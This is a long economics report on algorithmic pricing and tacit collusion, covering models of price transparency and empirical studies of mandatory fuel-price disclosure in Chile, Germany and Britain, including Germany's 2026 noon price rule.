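How much data a rival needs to work out a pricing rule depends on what the rule reacts to. If it reacts only to the rival's current price, as in Lamba and Zhuk's model, the rival needs one trial for each possible price. With 15 prices there are more than 400 quadrillion possible rules, but 15 trials identify the right one, because each trial reveals the rule's response to one price. Against a program that reprices every ten minutes, this takes two and a half hours. If the rule always undercuts by the same percentage and the rival already suspects this, one or two trials are enough.

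A pricing program is much harder to decode if it remembers past prices. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained chose a price based on both sellers' last prices, which gives 225 possible situations, compared with 15 if they used only one seller's price. A rival controls only its own price, so it cannot freely choose which situations to test. Lamba and Zhuk concede that a seller may be unable to decipher a program with many internal states, and that some programs are dangerous to test. For example, if a program answers any price cut with a permanent price war, testing a price cut would start that war.

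Prices that do not change also reveal very little. The repricing dashboard that Hillenbrand and colleagues gave their participants had nine prices and could produce 67,068 different rules. Five observed prices can form at most 59,049 different sequences, so some of these rules take at least six observations to tell apart. In equilibrium, even thousands of observations may not be enough. Hillenbrand and colleagues found 395 rules that can support an equilibrium in which both sellers always charge the lowest price. All 156,025 pairs of these rules would produce the same price record, because the rules differ only in how they would respond to prices that nobody is charging. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with higher prices, where 627 pairs of rules can keep prices above the minimum.

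In a real market, prices often move for reasons unrelated to a rival's behaviour. If the wholesale cost of petrol rises, two stations may raise their prices together although neither is following the other. To find out whether a rival is following it, a seller has to change its own price at times unrelated to costs and see how the rival responds. The rival's pricing rule must also stay the same during the test. Ittoo and Petit point out that Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the best policy when rivals are learning too, because each program's environment keeps changing. For the same reason, what a seller has learned about a rival's rule can go out of date.

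A firm may not need to decode a rival's whole algorithm, and decoding part of it is easier. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly prices from five large online retailers to work out how often each one repriced, and found that the faster ones appeared to use automated rules. They had no access to the retailers' software. A competitor could make the same inferences and also experiment by changing its own prices.

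According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that a secret Amazon algorithm worked out which products' prices rivals tended to match, raised those prices, and kept them high once the rivals had followed. Amazon rejects the allegations, and the case is ongoing.

If the claim is true, Amazon did not need to know its rivals' full rules, only whether they would follow a price rise. A firm can learn this from a few observations. Suppose a rival that matches prices follows 90% of rises within a day, while one that doesn't match happens to raise its own price on 20% of days. If a firm starts out thinking the two types equally likely and then sees a rival follow three rises in a row, it can conclude that the rival is about 91 times as likely to be matching its prices as not.

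### Using a decoded rule against its owner

Decoding can also break up collusion. In an experiment described in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, two programs learned to collude, and the researcher then retrained one while the other kept its strategy. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy, usually a more competitive one. This fits the profitable deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. Training programs together doesn't ensure that their rules will hold up against a rival trained to exploit them.

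Tit-for-tat with instant reactions is much harder to exploit. Whether decoding helps or hurts collusion therefore depends on which rule rivals discover. A firm with a matching rule wants rivals to understand it, as firm 1 does in Salcedo's example, but a firm whose program settled on high prices by habit is better off if rivals don't work out its strategy.

Exploiting some programs, though, leads a rival to charge more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) contains the mathematics behind the work by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mentioned earlier. One seller uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have. The other chooses its strategy to earn as much as possible against that program. Prices end up at a substantial fraction of the highest price buyers will pay, even when the competitive price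 is close to zero.

Retraining can serve as a test for collusion, because in the experiments the retrained program changed its strategy only if the two programs had been colluding. An investigator would not need to do the retraining, because *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* shows that the random prices a program tries while learning act as natural experiments. Data from one firm's program can therefore reveal whether the firm could have earned more by pricing differently. The test worked very well in simulations, where the researcher controlled the market.

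It also catches programs that an investigator might clear because they don't use rivals' prices. Some programs in these experiments learned to punish themselves. After such a program cuts its price, it earns low profits for a while, which makes it less likely to cut again. High prices then last even though neither program reacts to the other, and a rival that tested the program with different prices would see no response.

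## Price transparency for rivals and for shoppers in theory

A seller must see a rival's prices to match its price cuts or work out its pricing rule. Shoppers use the same prices to find the cheapest seller, so publishing prices can help or hurt a cartel. Economists long studied these two effects separately, starting with the effect on sellers.

### Catching a secret price cut

In the simplest model of collusion, about 7,000 shops that react within a day can hold the monopoly price. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, explained that real sellers can't do this because they have to police their agreement and often lack the information to do so. He had in mind sellers who deal with each customer privately, so a cheat can offer a discount that rivals don't see.

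Discounts leak, though. If rivals have a probability $p$ of hearing about any one discount, and the cheat gives it to $n$ customers, the probability that they hear of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, rivals find out 10% of the time if the cheat offers a discount to ten customers, 63% of the time with 100 customers, and almost always with 1,000. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against small buyers than against large ones. A supplier can quietly cut its price for one chain store but not for a thousand corner shops. He also remarked that nobody had found a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without rivals noticing. A public price on a website is the extreme case, since software can read it within minutes.

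Even if a discount stays secret, rivals can notice that they are losing customers, but it is hard to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who should lose 30% of rounds has about a one in 12 chance of losing 20 or more out of 50. The chance of losing 40 or more out of 100 is about one in 50, and the chance of losing 400 or more out of 1,000 is practically zero. A shop with 1,000 sales a day collects that much evidence daily, while a firm that signs a few large contracts a year may never collect it.

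Stigler calculated how many customers a cheat could win before its rivals became suspicious. In a market with 100 buyers, each of whom returns to the same seller 95% of the time, a cheat with one rival can raise its sales by about 3% undetected. With nine rivals, it can take about 4% of each one's customers, which raises its own sales by 38%, and each rival could still put its loss down to chance. This explains why adding sellers undermines collusion even when they are all patient.

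When government officials open sealed bids in public and reveal each bidder's name and price, a cartel can see exactly which members kept to their agreement. Stigler predicted that collusion would always work better against buyers who fully and truthfully report the prices they are offered.

### Price wars without a cheat

The market with vanishing demand described earlier, where price wars cost sellers a tenth of the collusive profit, is a simplified version of the model in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In the original, firms choose how much to produce, and they see the market price but not each other's output or the state of demand. They pick a trigger price and hold back output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

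In this model, no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know this. When the price falls, they know that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry that gets price data every week. In a collusive week there is a 2.5% chance that the price falls below the trigger, which starts a price war lasting ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one war a year and spend a fifth of the time at war. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In the model, the wars keep collusion going, but an observer of the railways might have taken their repeated price wars as evidence that collusion kept failing and that no one needed to intervene.

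Poor information also keeps collusion partial when there is no price war. Firms do best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would, because this reduces the temptation to cheat and so allows shorter and rarer price wars. Green and Porter assumed that firms would need an explicit agreement, because the scheme is complicated and requires close coordination. If they are right, sellers who can't see each other's prices have more need to talk than sellers who can.

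### Shoppers who compare prices

The standard models of shoppers do not include collusion. Suppose two sellers produce the same product at zero cost, and each buyer wants one unit and will pay up to 1. A share $s$ of the buyers sees both prices and buys from the cheaper seller. The rest pick a seller at random. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) used a market of this kind to explain why shops hold sales.

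No fixed price can last here. If both sellers charge the same price, either can cut it by a hair and win every buyer who compares. If the price falls far enough, a seller does better by going back to 1 and living off the buyers who don't compare. So each seller keeps changing its price at random, to stop the other from undercutting it reliably. A seller that charges 1 sells only to its half of the buyers who don't compare and earns $(1-s)/2$. Every other price it might choose must earn the same on average, and so the lowest price worth charging is

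$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

If half the buyers compare prices, prices range from 1/3 to 1. The buyers who compare pay 0.45 on average and the others pay 0.55. If 80% compare, these averages fall to 0.18 and 0.27. So buyers who never compare also gain when more buyers do.

Dale Stahl's 1989 model adds the option of paying to look at a second price. *Supply- vs. Demand-Side Transparency* (Garrod and Olczak, 2021) uses a version with two sellers. Suppose again that half the buyers compare for free, and that a second look costs the others 0.10. A buyer who finds the highest price on the market would save 45% of it on average by looking again. A second look is therefore worthwhile if that price is above about 0.22, so no seller charges more than that. The average price paid drops from 0.50 to 0.11, even though no one pays for a second look.

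Low search costs do little to reduce prices if very few buyers compare prices for free. When one buyer in 100 does, a search cost of one cent is enough to bring the highest price back to 1, and buyers pay 0.99 on average.

### Collusion when some shoppers compare

Now suppose the same two sellers collude at a price of 1, and each sees the other's price after every round. Each seller earns 1/2 a round by colluding. A seller that undercuts slightly keeps its half of the buyers who don't compare prices and wins all of those who do, earning $(1+s)/2$ in that round. After that, the sellers compete forever, and each earns $(1-s)/2$ a round.

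So cheating gains $s/2$ once and loses $s/2$ in every later round. Colluding pays if

$$\frac{s}{2}\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{s}{2},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 1/2, whatever $s$ is.

| Share of buyers who compare | Profit from colluding | Profit from undercutting | Profit from competing | Average price paid under competition | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
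| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Better-informed shoppers leave collusion exactly as stable as before, because they increase both the reward for cheating and the punishment for it by the same amount. But collusion raises prices more when more shoppers compare them. When 20% of buyers compare prices, collusion raises the average price by a quarter, from 0.80 to 1. When 80% do, it raises the average price fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.

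Lowering the cost of checking a second price makes it easier for sellers to collude. If checking costs 0.10 and half the buyers compare for free, competing sellers earn only about 0.06 each. Undercutting still earns 0.75, because buyers who don't compare never find out about the cut. The punishment is now harsher and the temptation is the same, so a discount factor of 0.36 is enough to sustain collusion.

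### Products that are not identical

Schultz (2002), in *Transparency and Tacit Collusion in a Differentiated Market*, a working paper that preceded a 2005 journal article, found that the balance no longer holds when the products differ. For example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with buyers spread evenly along it. Walking the whole street costs a buyer 0.4, and every buyer values the product at 1.2. The walking cost can also represent a preference for one brand over the other. Informed buyers know both prices before they set out, and the rest go to the nearer shop. The most profitable collusive price is 1, which earns each shop 0.50.

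| Informed buyers | Price under competition | One-round gain from undercutting | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.113 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Here, informing shoppers makes collusion harder. A shop has to cut its price substantially to attract people who live near its rival, and it also gives the lower price to uninformed customers who would have come anyway. If only half the buyers are informed, undercutting is barely profitable. As more become informed, the gain from undercutting grows 18-fold while the punishment only triples.

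Rasch and Herre (2013), in *Customer-side transparency, elastic demand, and tacit collusion under differentiation*, reached the opposite result by letting buyers purchase more when prices fall. If the products differ a lot, better-informed buyers make collusion easier. If the products are similar, a small increase in buyers' information also makes collusion easier, but a large increase makes it harder.

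The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt therefore had good reason in 2019 to call the effect of consumer transparency on the stability of collusion ambiguous. In each model the effect is definite, but it depends on how similar the products are and how buyers respond to prices. The two authorities also expected that software used by shoppers could make collusion more or less stable, depending on the market.

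The dispute matters less for sellers that reprice daily, because they are patient enough to collude in any of these examples. The clear effect of shoppers' information is on the price shoppers pay when sellers are not colluding.

### Publishing prices to everyone

In the examples so far, sellers see each other's prices perfectly. Garrod and Olczak combined informed shoppers with sellers that never see each other's prices and, as in Stigler's market, have to infer cheating from their own sales. Suppose two sellers offer identical products to ten buyers per round, and buyers who see only one price can't easily check the other. The sellers treat a round in which all ten buyers go to one seller as a sign of cheating. This happens in 0.2% of rounds when nobody has cheated. If one seller has undercut the other, it happens in 1.3% of rounds when 30% of buyers compare prices, and in 35% of rounds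 when 80% do.

Shoppers who compare prices therefore help sellers detect secret price cuts, because the more shoppers find a cut, the more obvious it is to the seller they leave. In Garrod and Olczak's formula, the minimum discount factor needed for collusion falls from 0.99 to 0.74 as the share of buyers who compare prices rises from 30% to 80%.

In this model, giving only shoppers more information lowers the profit from collusion, because sellers need longer price wars to deter cheating. This effect shrinks as sellers see each other's prices more clearly, and it disappears once they never mistake bad luck for cheating. Near that point, a measure that informs both sides helps the sellers. Garrod and Olczak cite the Danish competition authority, which in 1993 began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete firms had actually charged. It wanted to encourage buyers to shop around, but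 it made secret discounts harder to hide. By contrast, in 2016 the British authority restricted price announcements and the publication of sales data in the cement industry.

Schultz (2017), in *Collusion in Markets with Imperfect Price Information on Both Sides*, is more optimistic about informing both firms and consumers. In the model, each seller sees the other's price only some of the time. Under two standard assumptions about how information spreads, better informing both sides makes collusion harder when firms are easier to inform than consumers. Firms that are easy to inform probably know most prices already, so a public price list would mainly give new information to shoppers.

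The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Schultz studies how patient sellers must be to collude at all, while Garrod and Olczak study how much patient sellers earn by colluding. Pricing software that checks rivals' websites every few minutes gives sellers close to perfect information and makes them effectively very patient. Publishing prices should then do little to help sellers collude, but it can't be relied on to stop them from colluding either. Studies of fuel markets have measured the effects of government efforts to publish prices.

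More information can also hurt a cartel. Garrod and Olczak mention a result by Sugaya and Wolitzky about firms that agree to stay out of each other's home markets. A firm that knows its rival's exact price in the rival's home market can break the agreement by entering at the most profitable price.

### When software does the shopping

A shopping program can compare every seller's price with almost no effort. In the example with identical products, this moves $s$ towards 1 and the competitive price towards zero. If the sellers collude, though, they all charge the same price, so comparing prices saves the shopper nothing. Rivals' pricing software can also read any price feed that shopping programs can read, unless sellers quote prices privately.

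In *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, the law professor Gal (2023) argues that buyers' programs should bargain as well as compare offers. Gal notes that models of collusion between algorithms assume many small purchases at public prices. Programs that buy for large groups could instead place a few big orders and negotiate them in private. A supplier could accept such an order without changing its online price, so its rivals would see no price cut to retaliate against. Rivals would also find it harder to tell whether they had lost sales to cheating or to a weak market. The programs could also refuse to buy above a certain price, or delay purchases until prices fell.

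Stigler's formula suggests that keeping discounts secret does a lot to limit collusion. If each discount has a 1% chance of leaking, a seller that gives a discount to 1,000 separate shoppers is nearly certain to be caught, while a seller that gives it to a single program buying for all 1,000 has a 1% chance of being caught. Making orders larger and rarer does less by itself, since two patient sellers that can see each other's deals could collude even if each group bought only once a year.

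The proposal has drawbacks. An overly powerful buying group could push prices so low that new suppliers stay away, and Gal notes that groups may need some protection from antitrust law. Private deals may also require human negotiators.

Gal also describes an idea from Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest. An online marketplace would reward a seller that cuts its price by continuing to show that seller to shoppers for some time, even if rivals then charge less. This would delay the punishment for cheating, as a long reaction lag does. Two patient sellers can collude despite a lag of many years, so the idea is more promising against sellers or programs that are much less patient or have not yet settled into collusion.

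Shopping software can raise prices even when sellers don't collude. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a marketplace with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality, and lists only two of them. Without AI, buyers see only the two listed products and give too much weight to whichever stands out more, price or quality. An AI assistant picks the best two of all three for each buyer, who then makes the same kind of mistake when choosing between them. An AI agent picks the best product, and the buyer only approves the purchase.

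If the marketplace lists the high- and low-quality products, the assistant brings in a close substitute for both, and their prices fall. If it lists the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can raise both prices. The middle seller appears next to the high-quality product for some buyers and next to the low-quality one for others, but it can charge only one price. To win the buyers who care least about quality, it would have to charge everyone less, so it may not try. The agent can also raise prices in this market because it fully values the difference in quality. Buyers who compare products themselves underrate that difference, which keeps prices down.

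In Varian's market the products were identical, so buyers could only learn about prices. When products differ in quality, an assistant that assesses quality well can make sellers compete less. Some buyers can also lose even when the assistant ranks the products correctly and prices fall, which Guo and colleagues call the "alignment paradox". A buyer who used to choose the best product over the worst may now see the best next to the middle one, notice the price gap more than the quality gap, and switch to the middle product even though it suits them less.

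Sellers in this model set their prices once, so it covers ordinary competition, not collusion. It also assumes that the software already knows what each buyer wants. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Kumar and colleagues in which the software has to ask. Better matching lets sellers charge more, so a marketplace that earns a commission on sales may want to ask shoppers more questions than one that only wants them to buy something. The higher prices can cancel out what shoppers gain from finding a product that suits them better.

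## What price transparency did in fuel markets

In theory, publishing prices may help shoppers more than sellers, or the other way round. Petrol is well suited to testing which happens in practice. A litre is nearly the same at every station, so stations compete mostly on price and location. Each has only a few rivals within easy driving distance, which gives researchers thousands of small markets to compare. Wholesale prices and fuel taxes are public, so researchers can estimate what a station earns on each litre, which is much harder to do for most other shops.

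Chile, Germany and Britain have also run something close to an experiment by requiring stations to report their prices, which anyone can then look up. Drivers and rival stations get the same information at the same time.

The data record what each station charged but not how many litres it sold, which is a large gap. A driver who switches to a cheaper station or fills up at a cheaper hour saves money even if the average posted price stays the same, and researchers can't see that saving from posted prices alone.

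### Chile's price website

In 2012 Chile began requiring stations to report their prices to a public website. The economist Fernando Luco (2019) found that stations' margins then rose by about 10% on average. They rose most in the areas where drivers searched for prices least.

A model in which only shoppers gain information, such as Varian's, can't produce this result, because its prices fall as more buyers compare them. If disclosure raised margins in Chile, the website must have helped the stations too. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, think it probably made collusion more stable by letting stations watch each other. They give the same explanation for the Danish concrete case. Prices rose there after publication, and Denmark soon repealed the policy, as Montag recounts in an article for ProMarket.

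The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since a higher margin doesn't show how stations came to charge more. The rise was also small. For a station that earns 10 cents a litre, a 10% increase in margin adds one cent.

### Germany's price database

In 2011 the Bundeskartellamt concluded that fuel prices were higher than they would be if competition worked properly, and blamed drivers' lack of information. Since September 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to the authority's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The unit passes the data free of charge to apps and websites, which numbered 44 after the first year.

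Stations learned much less from the database than drivers did, because the big oil companies already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day. Montag and colleagues therefore treat the database as a change in what drivers know and adapt Varian's model accordingly. They assume that the new information reaches a random share of drivers. Drivers who already compared prices learn nothing new from an app, so the apps have the largest effect where few people compared prices before.

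In the table's example, the apps reach a fifth of drivers, costs are zero, and no driver will pay more than 1.

| Drivers comparing before | Drivers comparing afterwards | Average price paid before | Average price paid afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Montag and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing petrol with diesel. German diesel drivers cover about twice as many kilometres a year as petrol drivers, so they gain more from finding a cheap station. Data from price apps show that diesel drivers took more interest in prices both before and after the database started. The same stations sell both fuels, and drivers can't switch between the two. If the model is right, disclosure should have lowered petrol prices more than diesel prices.

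Montag and colleagues used the official database for prices after September 2013 and 20.5 million price reports from users of an early app for the year before. They compared German stations with French ones, which had been in a similar database since 2007 and faced no rule change. Their method gives more weight to the French stations and weeks that best match the German price trend before the law.

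In this comparison, disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. The effects on the two fuels differed most in the first five months, then both settled between 1% and 2%.

Montag puts the fall at four to six cents a litre for petrol and two to four cents for diesel. Stations' margins were only around 10 cents, because most of the pump price is tax and crude oil, so a 3% fall at the pump cut them substantially.

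Drivers who had never compared prices gained the most. The average price in a local market fell by more than the lowest price, which drivers who did compare had already been paying. The expensive brands owned by the big oil companies cut their prices more than other stations did, and stations with no rival within five kilometres cut theirs least.

Publicity also helped lower prices, which fell further where local radio stations later began announcing the lowest fuel prices in their area. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) conclude in the published version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, that disclosure works best when shoppers know little beforehand, there are many sellers and information campaigns accompany the law.

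### Why two studies of the same law disagree

Ralf Dewenter and co-authors had studied the same German law by comparing Germany with other European countries, and they reached the opposite conclusion, that prices went up.

Both teams take the price change in Germany and subtract the change in places where the rules stayed the same. They attribute the difference to the database, but it also includes the effect of anything else that happened only in Germany or only in the comparison countries. The effect they are trying to measure is a few cents on a litre that cost around €1.50. A small shift in one country's supply costs or fuel taxes could hide it or reverse its sign, so the results depend heavily on which countries are used for comparison.

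It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Montag and colleagues still found that prices fell when they repeated their analysis with weekly national averages, using 26 other EU countries as the comparison group. Their weighting may explain part of the difference, since a simple comparison gives equal weight to countries whose prices were already diverging from Germany's and countries whose prices moved with Germany's.

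The early data in Montag and colleagues' study may be a weakness, because app users chose which prices to report, while the official database used later contains every price. If users mostly reported high prices, the switch to complete data would look like a price fall, and if they mostly reported bargains, the estimate would understate the true fall. National averages don't have this problem, so the repeat analysis using them is reassuring.

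The most convincing check uses only German stations. Montag and colleagues compared those that had rivals nearby with those that had none. Both groups paid German taxes, bought from the same wholesalers and joined the database on the same day. Prices fell more at the stations with nearby rivals. A cost change that affected all of Germany would not explain that pattern, so the evidence suggests that transparency lowered prices, though only slightly.

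### Showing drivers only the cheapest stations

Austria's official website lists only the cheapest half of the stations near an address, because the regulator worried that full publication would encourage tacit collusion. Germany has not tried hiding prices this way, so Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, simulated the effect by fitting a model of German stations and drivers to 2017 prices and then changing how many stations the apps display.

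Hiding the higher prices from drivers has two opposite effects on what stations charge. Drivers have fewer offers to compare, which weakens competition. But a station missing from the list loses the drivers who rely on it, so it has a reason to cut its price to get back on. Martin estimates that when the list shows only the cheapest half of prices, the loss of comparisons raises average prices by 1.1% and competition for a place on the list lowers them by 1.6%, for a net fall of 0.5%.

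Drivers do best when the apps show only the cheapest 20% of stations, which cuts their fuel spending by 1.2%. An even shorter list would lower prices further but leave drivers worse off overall, because the cheapest stations are often farther away or have fewer amenities. Even under the Austrian rule, drivers who use the apps are slightly worse off because it steers them to less convenient stations. The gains go to drivers who don't use the apps, since they pay the lower prices wherever they stop.

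The stations in Martin's model don't react to each other over time, so the model leaves out collusion. Martin defends this by arguing that collusion is unlikely because competition authorities watch fuel markets closely. But the prices in the model come from 2017, the year pricing software spread through the German market.

The economist Justus Haucap has proposed a similar restriction to the German parliament. It would let the government limit the apps to showing drivers only the lowest prices. Station operators could still read their rivals' price boards from the road, but software that relies on the apps would no longer get the expensive stations' prices.

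### When stations began to use pricing software

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) conducted the study of German petrol stations mentioned at the start of this report. Clark and Ershov summarise how it works in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). According to the trade press, software that learns from past results became widely available to German stations in 2017. A program could train on old prices in the public database and then use it to monitor every rival perfectly.

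Stations do not announce when they install such software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from prices. They measured four things for each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly its prices reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly they reacted to local weather

For each measure, they looked for the week when a station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. The method could mislabel some stations, but coincidental changes would be scattered over the whole period, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

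Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because a station might buy the software in response to market changes that would have raised its margins anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions made by the brand. When a brand's headquarters supports the software, for example by paying part of the cost, its stations become more likely to install it, regardless of local market conditions. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

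Adopting pricing software raised margins much more at stations that faced competition than at local monopolies. This difference suggests that the software weakened competition. Higher margins alone would not be proof, because the software might also raise them by better predicting when drivers will pay more, which would help a station with no rivals too.

The clearest evidence comes from markets with two or three stations. In local pairs, margins rose only when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, whereas better forecasting would have helped a lone adopter too. Where all the stations in these markets had adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none had. On a margin of 10 cents, that is about four cents a litre, roughly the amount by which disclosure had initially lowered the price of petrol.

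In markets where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the argument that fast matching removes the reward for undercutting, and gives less support to the idea that the algorithms coordinate by raising prices as a signal.

The study's method assumes that a brand's support for software affects a station's margins only through the software, which would be wrong if headquarters changed its pricing policy at the same time. Nobody outside the industry knows which stations bought from the same supplier, so the study can't rule out that a common program linked some of them. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of fuel-pricing software to find out. Every German station was in the database by 2017, so the study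 has no stations with software but without public prices, and it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the public price data.

### One price rise a day

Drivers found it harder to use the database as prices changed more often. Stations went from one cycle of price cuts and rises a day to seven or eight, and before 2026 they were changing their prices about 22 times a day. A driver could choose the cheapest station on an app and arrive to find that its price had changed.

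Fuel prices jumped after the Iran war began in February 2026. In response, Germany has let stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, since 1 April, though they may cut them at any time. Germany copied the rule from Austria, which adopted it in 2011, but left out Austria's limit on which prices drivers see.

The rule was meant to make prices easier to follow and to reduce sudden jumps, but it also gives every station a reason to start high. A station that sets its noon price too high can lower it within minutes, while one that sets it too low has to wait until the next day to raise it. The rule also makes it safer to lead a price rise. Because all stations raise prices at the same moment, none loses customers while it waits for the others to follow. Price leaders in Perth lost customers this way for a whole day.

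Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) published the first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, within weeks. They used price data from about 15,000 stations for the 14 days before and after the rule took effect on 1 April. For each station, they subtracted taxes and the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area from the pump price, and tested whether the remaining margin jumped on that date.

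Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by an estimated 2 to 3 cents, but they had been swinging so widely during the war that the change could easily be due to chance. Small chains and independent stations raised their petrol margins most, by nearly a cent more than the large chains. Jung and colleagues suggest that the large chains are more wary of regulators.

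Drivers could easily predict when prices would be low, with the cheapest fuel sold between about 7 a.m. and noon. The rule widened the gap between the 7 a.m. and noon prices by about 9 cents a litre. That is €4.50 on a 50-litre tank, so commuters who can stop on the way to work save money, while anyone who has to buy in the afternoon pays more.

These estimates need caution because the rule covered every station in the country from the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no untreated German stations for comparison. They had to assume that margins would otherwise have continued as before, even though their study period fell during an oil crisis and included Easter. Their data also can't show how many drivers switched to buying in the morning. If many did, the average driver paid less than the average posted price implies. Comparing Germany with a neighbouring country, as Montag and colleagues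 did for the database, would help make up for the missing control group.

Later official figures also indicate that the rule calmed prices, but they show margins falling back sooner than Jung and colleagues estimated. According to a government reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Bundestag, the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, peaked again on 8 April and then fell back to about its late-March level. At that point, Jung and colleagues' estimate for petrol was still close to 6 cents. The government reported the raw gap, while the researchers adjusted their main estimates for weekdays and holidays, which may explain part of the difference. Two weeks of data are not enough to determine which account is right.

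The government's first assessment was that fuel had probably not become cheaper but that prices were steadier through the day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, a trade-press report from June. The Bundeskartellamt's July release, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), also reported far fewer price swings. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for lower prices had still not arrived by September, and the upper house of parliament was discussing whether to abolish the rule.

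In December the governing coalition moved to scrap the noon rule at the end of the year, after only nine months, in an amendment described in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Die 12-Uhr-Regel für Tankstellen soll fallen* (2026). On many days, prices had jumped by more than 20 cents at noon. The average station changed its price eight times a day in the second quarter, compared with 22 times in the first. Stations had broken the rule more than 1.5 million times during the year, mostly close to noon.

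The coalition also plans a cap on fuel prices from January. Sepp Müller, a senior Christian Democrat in parliament, argued that if the noon rule stayed in force alongside the cap, stations might aim for the maximum price every day. Together, the two government rules would solve the coordination problem that sellers face when they try to collude, by giving every station a common price and a common time to set it.

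### Britain's live prices

Britain has relied on disclosure alone. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), proposed such a scheme in its 2023 study of the road fuel market, and the government launched one, Fuel Finder, on 2 February 2026. Stations must report any price change within 30 minutes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Fuel Finder* (2026) page. Apps and websites show the prices to drivers, and the data are open and include the time of each update.

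Rivals' software can read these data too, and a half-hour delay is far too short to protect competition. The delay also matters little to drivers as long as stations change their prices less often than German stations did before April.

The war started less than four weeks after the launch, which will make the scheme's effect hard to measure. In August, Jervis reported that British retailers were slow to lower their prices after wholesale costs fell (*Petrol station prices aren’t rising, but they’re slow at passing on savings*). The CMA planned another detailed report for the autumn.

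Slow price cuts show that competition is imperfect, but they don't show that Fuel Finder has failed, because retailers might have been even slower without it. Stations across the country came under the scheme at the same time, so researchers will probably have to rely on comparisons with other countries. The dispute over the German database shows how sensitive such comparisons can be.

### Whether drivers start to compare

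The effect of price disclosure may depend mainly on how many drivers start comparing prices once they can. That would explain two results that seem to conflict: disclosure did the most harm in Chile where drivers searched least, but the most good in Germany for petrol drivers, who had searched less than diesel drivers. German petrol drivers had a lot to learn about prices, and dozens of apps and some radio stations helped them. In the Chilean areas with little searching, drivers probably had as much to learn, but few of them looked, so stations used the price website more than their customers did.

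A small extension of the shopper model shows how much extra searching it takes. Suppose that a share $s_0$ of drivers compares prices before disclosure and a share $s_1$ afterwards. Competing stations then charge $1-s_0$ on average before and $1-s_1$ afterwards. But disclosure also creates a probability $q$ that the stations collude and charge everyone 1. Drivers pay less on average only if

$$q<1-\frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

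| Drivers comparing before | Drivers comparing afterwards | Disclosure helps if the chance of collusion stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 9% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |

Publishing fuel prices is worth a considerable risk of collusion if it doubles the number of drivers who compare them, but even a small risk cancels the benefit if hardly anyone starts comparing. German stations already knew their rivals' prices in 2013, so publication added little to the risk, and even a modest increase in comparing could lower prices.

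Drivers' habits also explain why the benefits fade or are shared unevenly. The effect of the German database shrank after the first months, and radio reports strengthened it again, which would make sense if some drivers stop checking prices once the novelty wears off. Under the noon rule, even drivers who know when fuel is cheapest gain nothing if they can't get to a station before noon.

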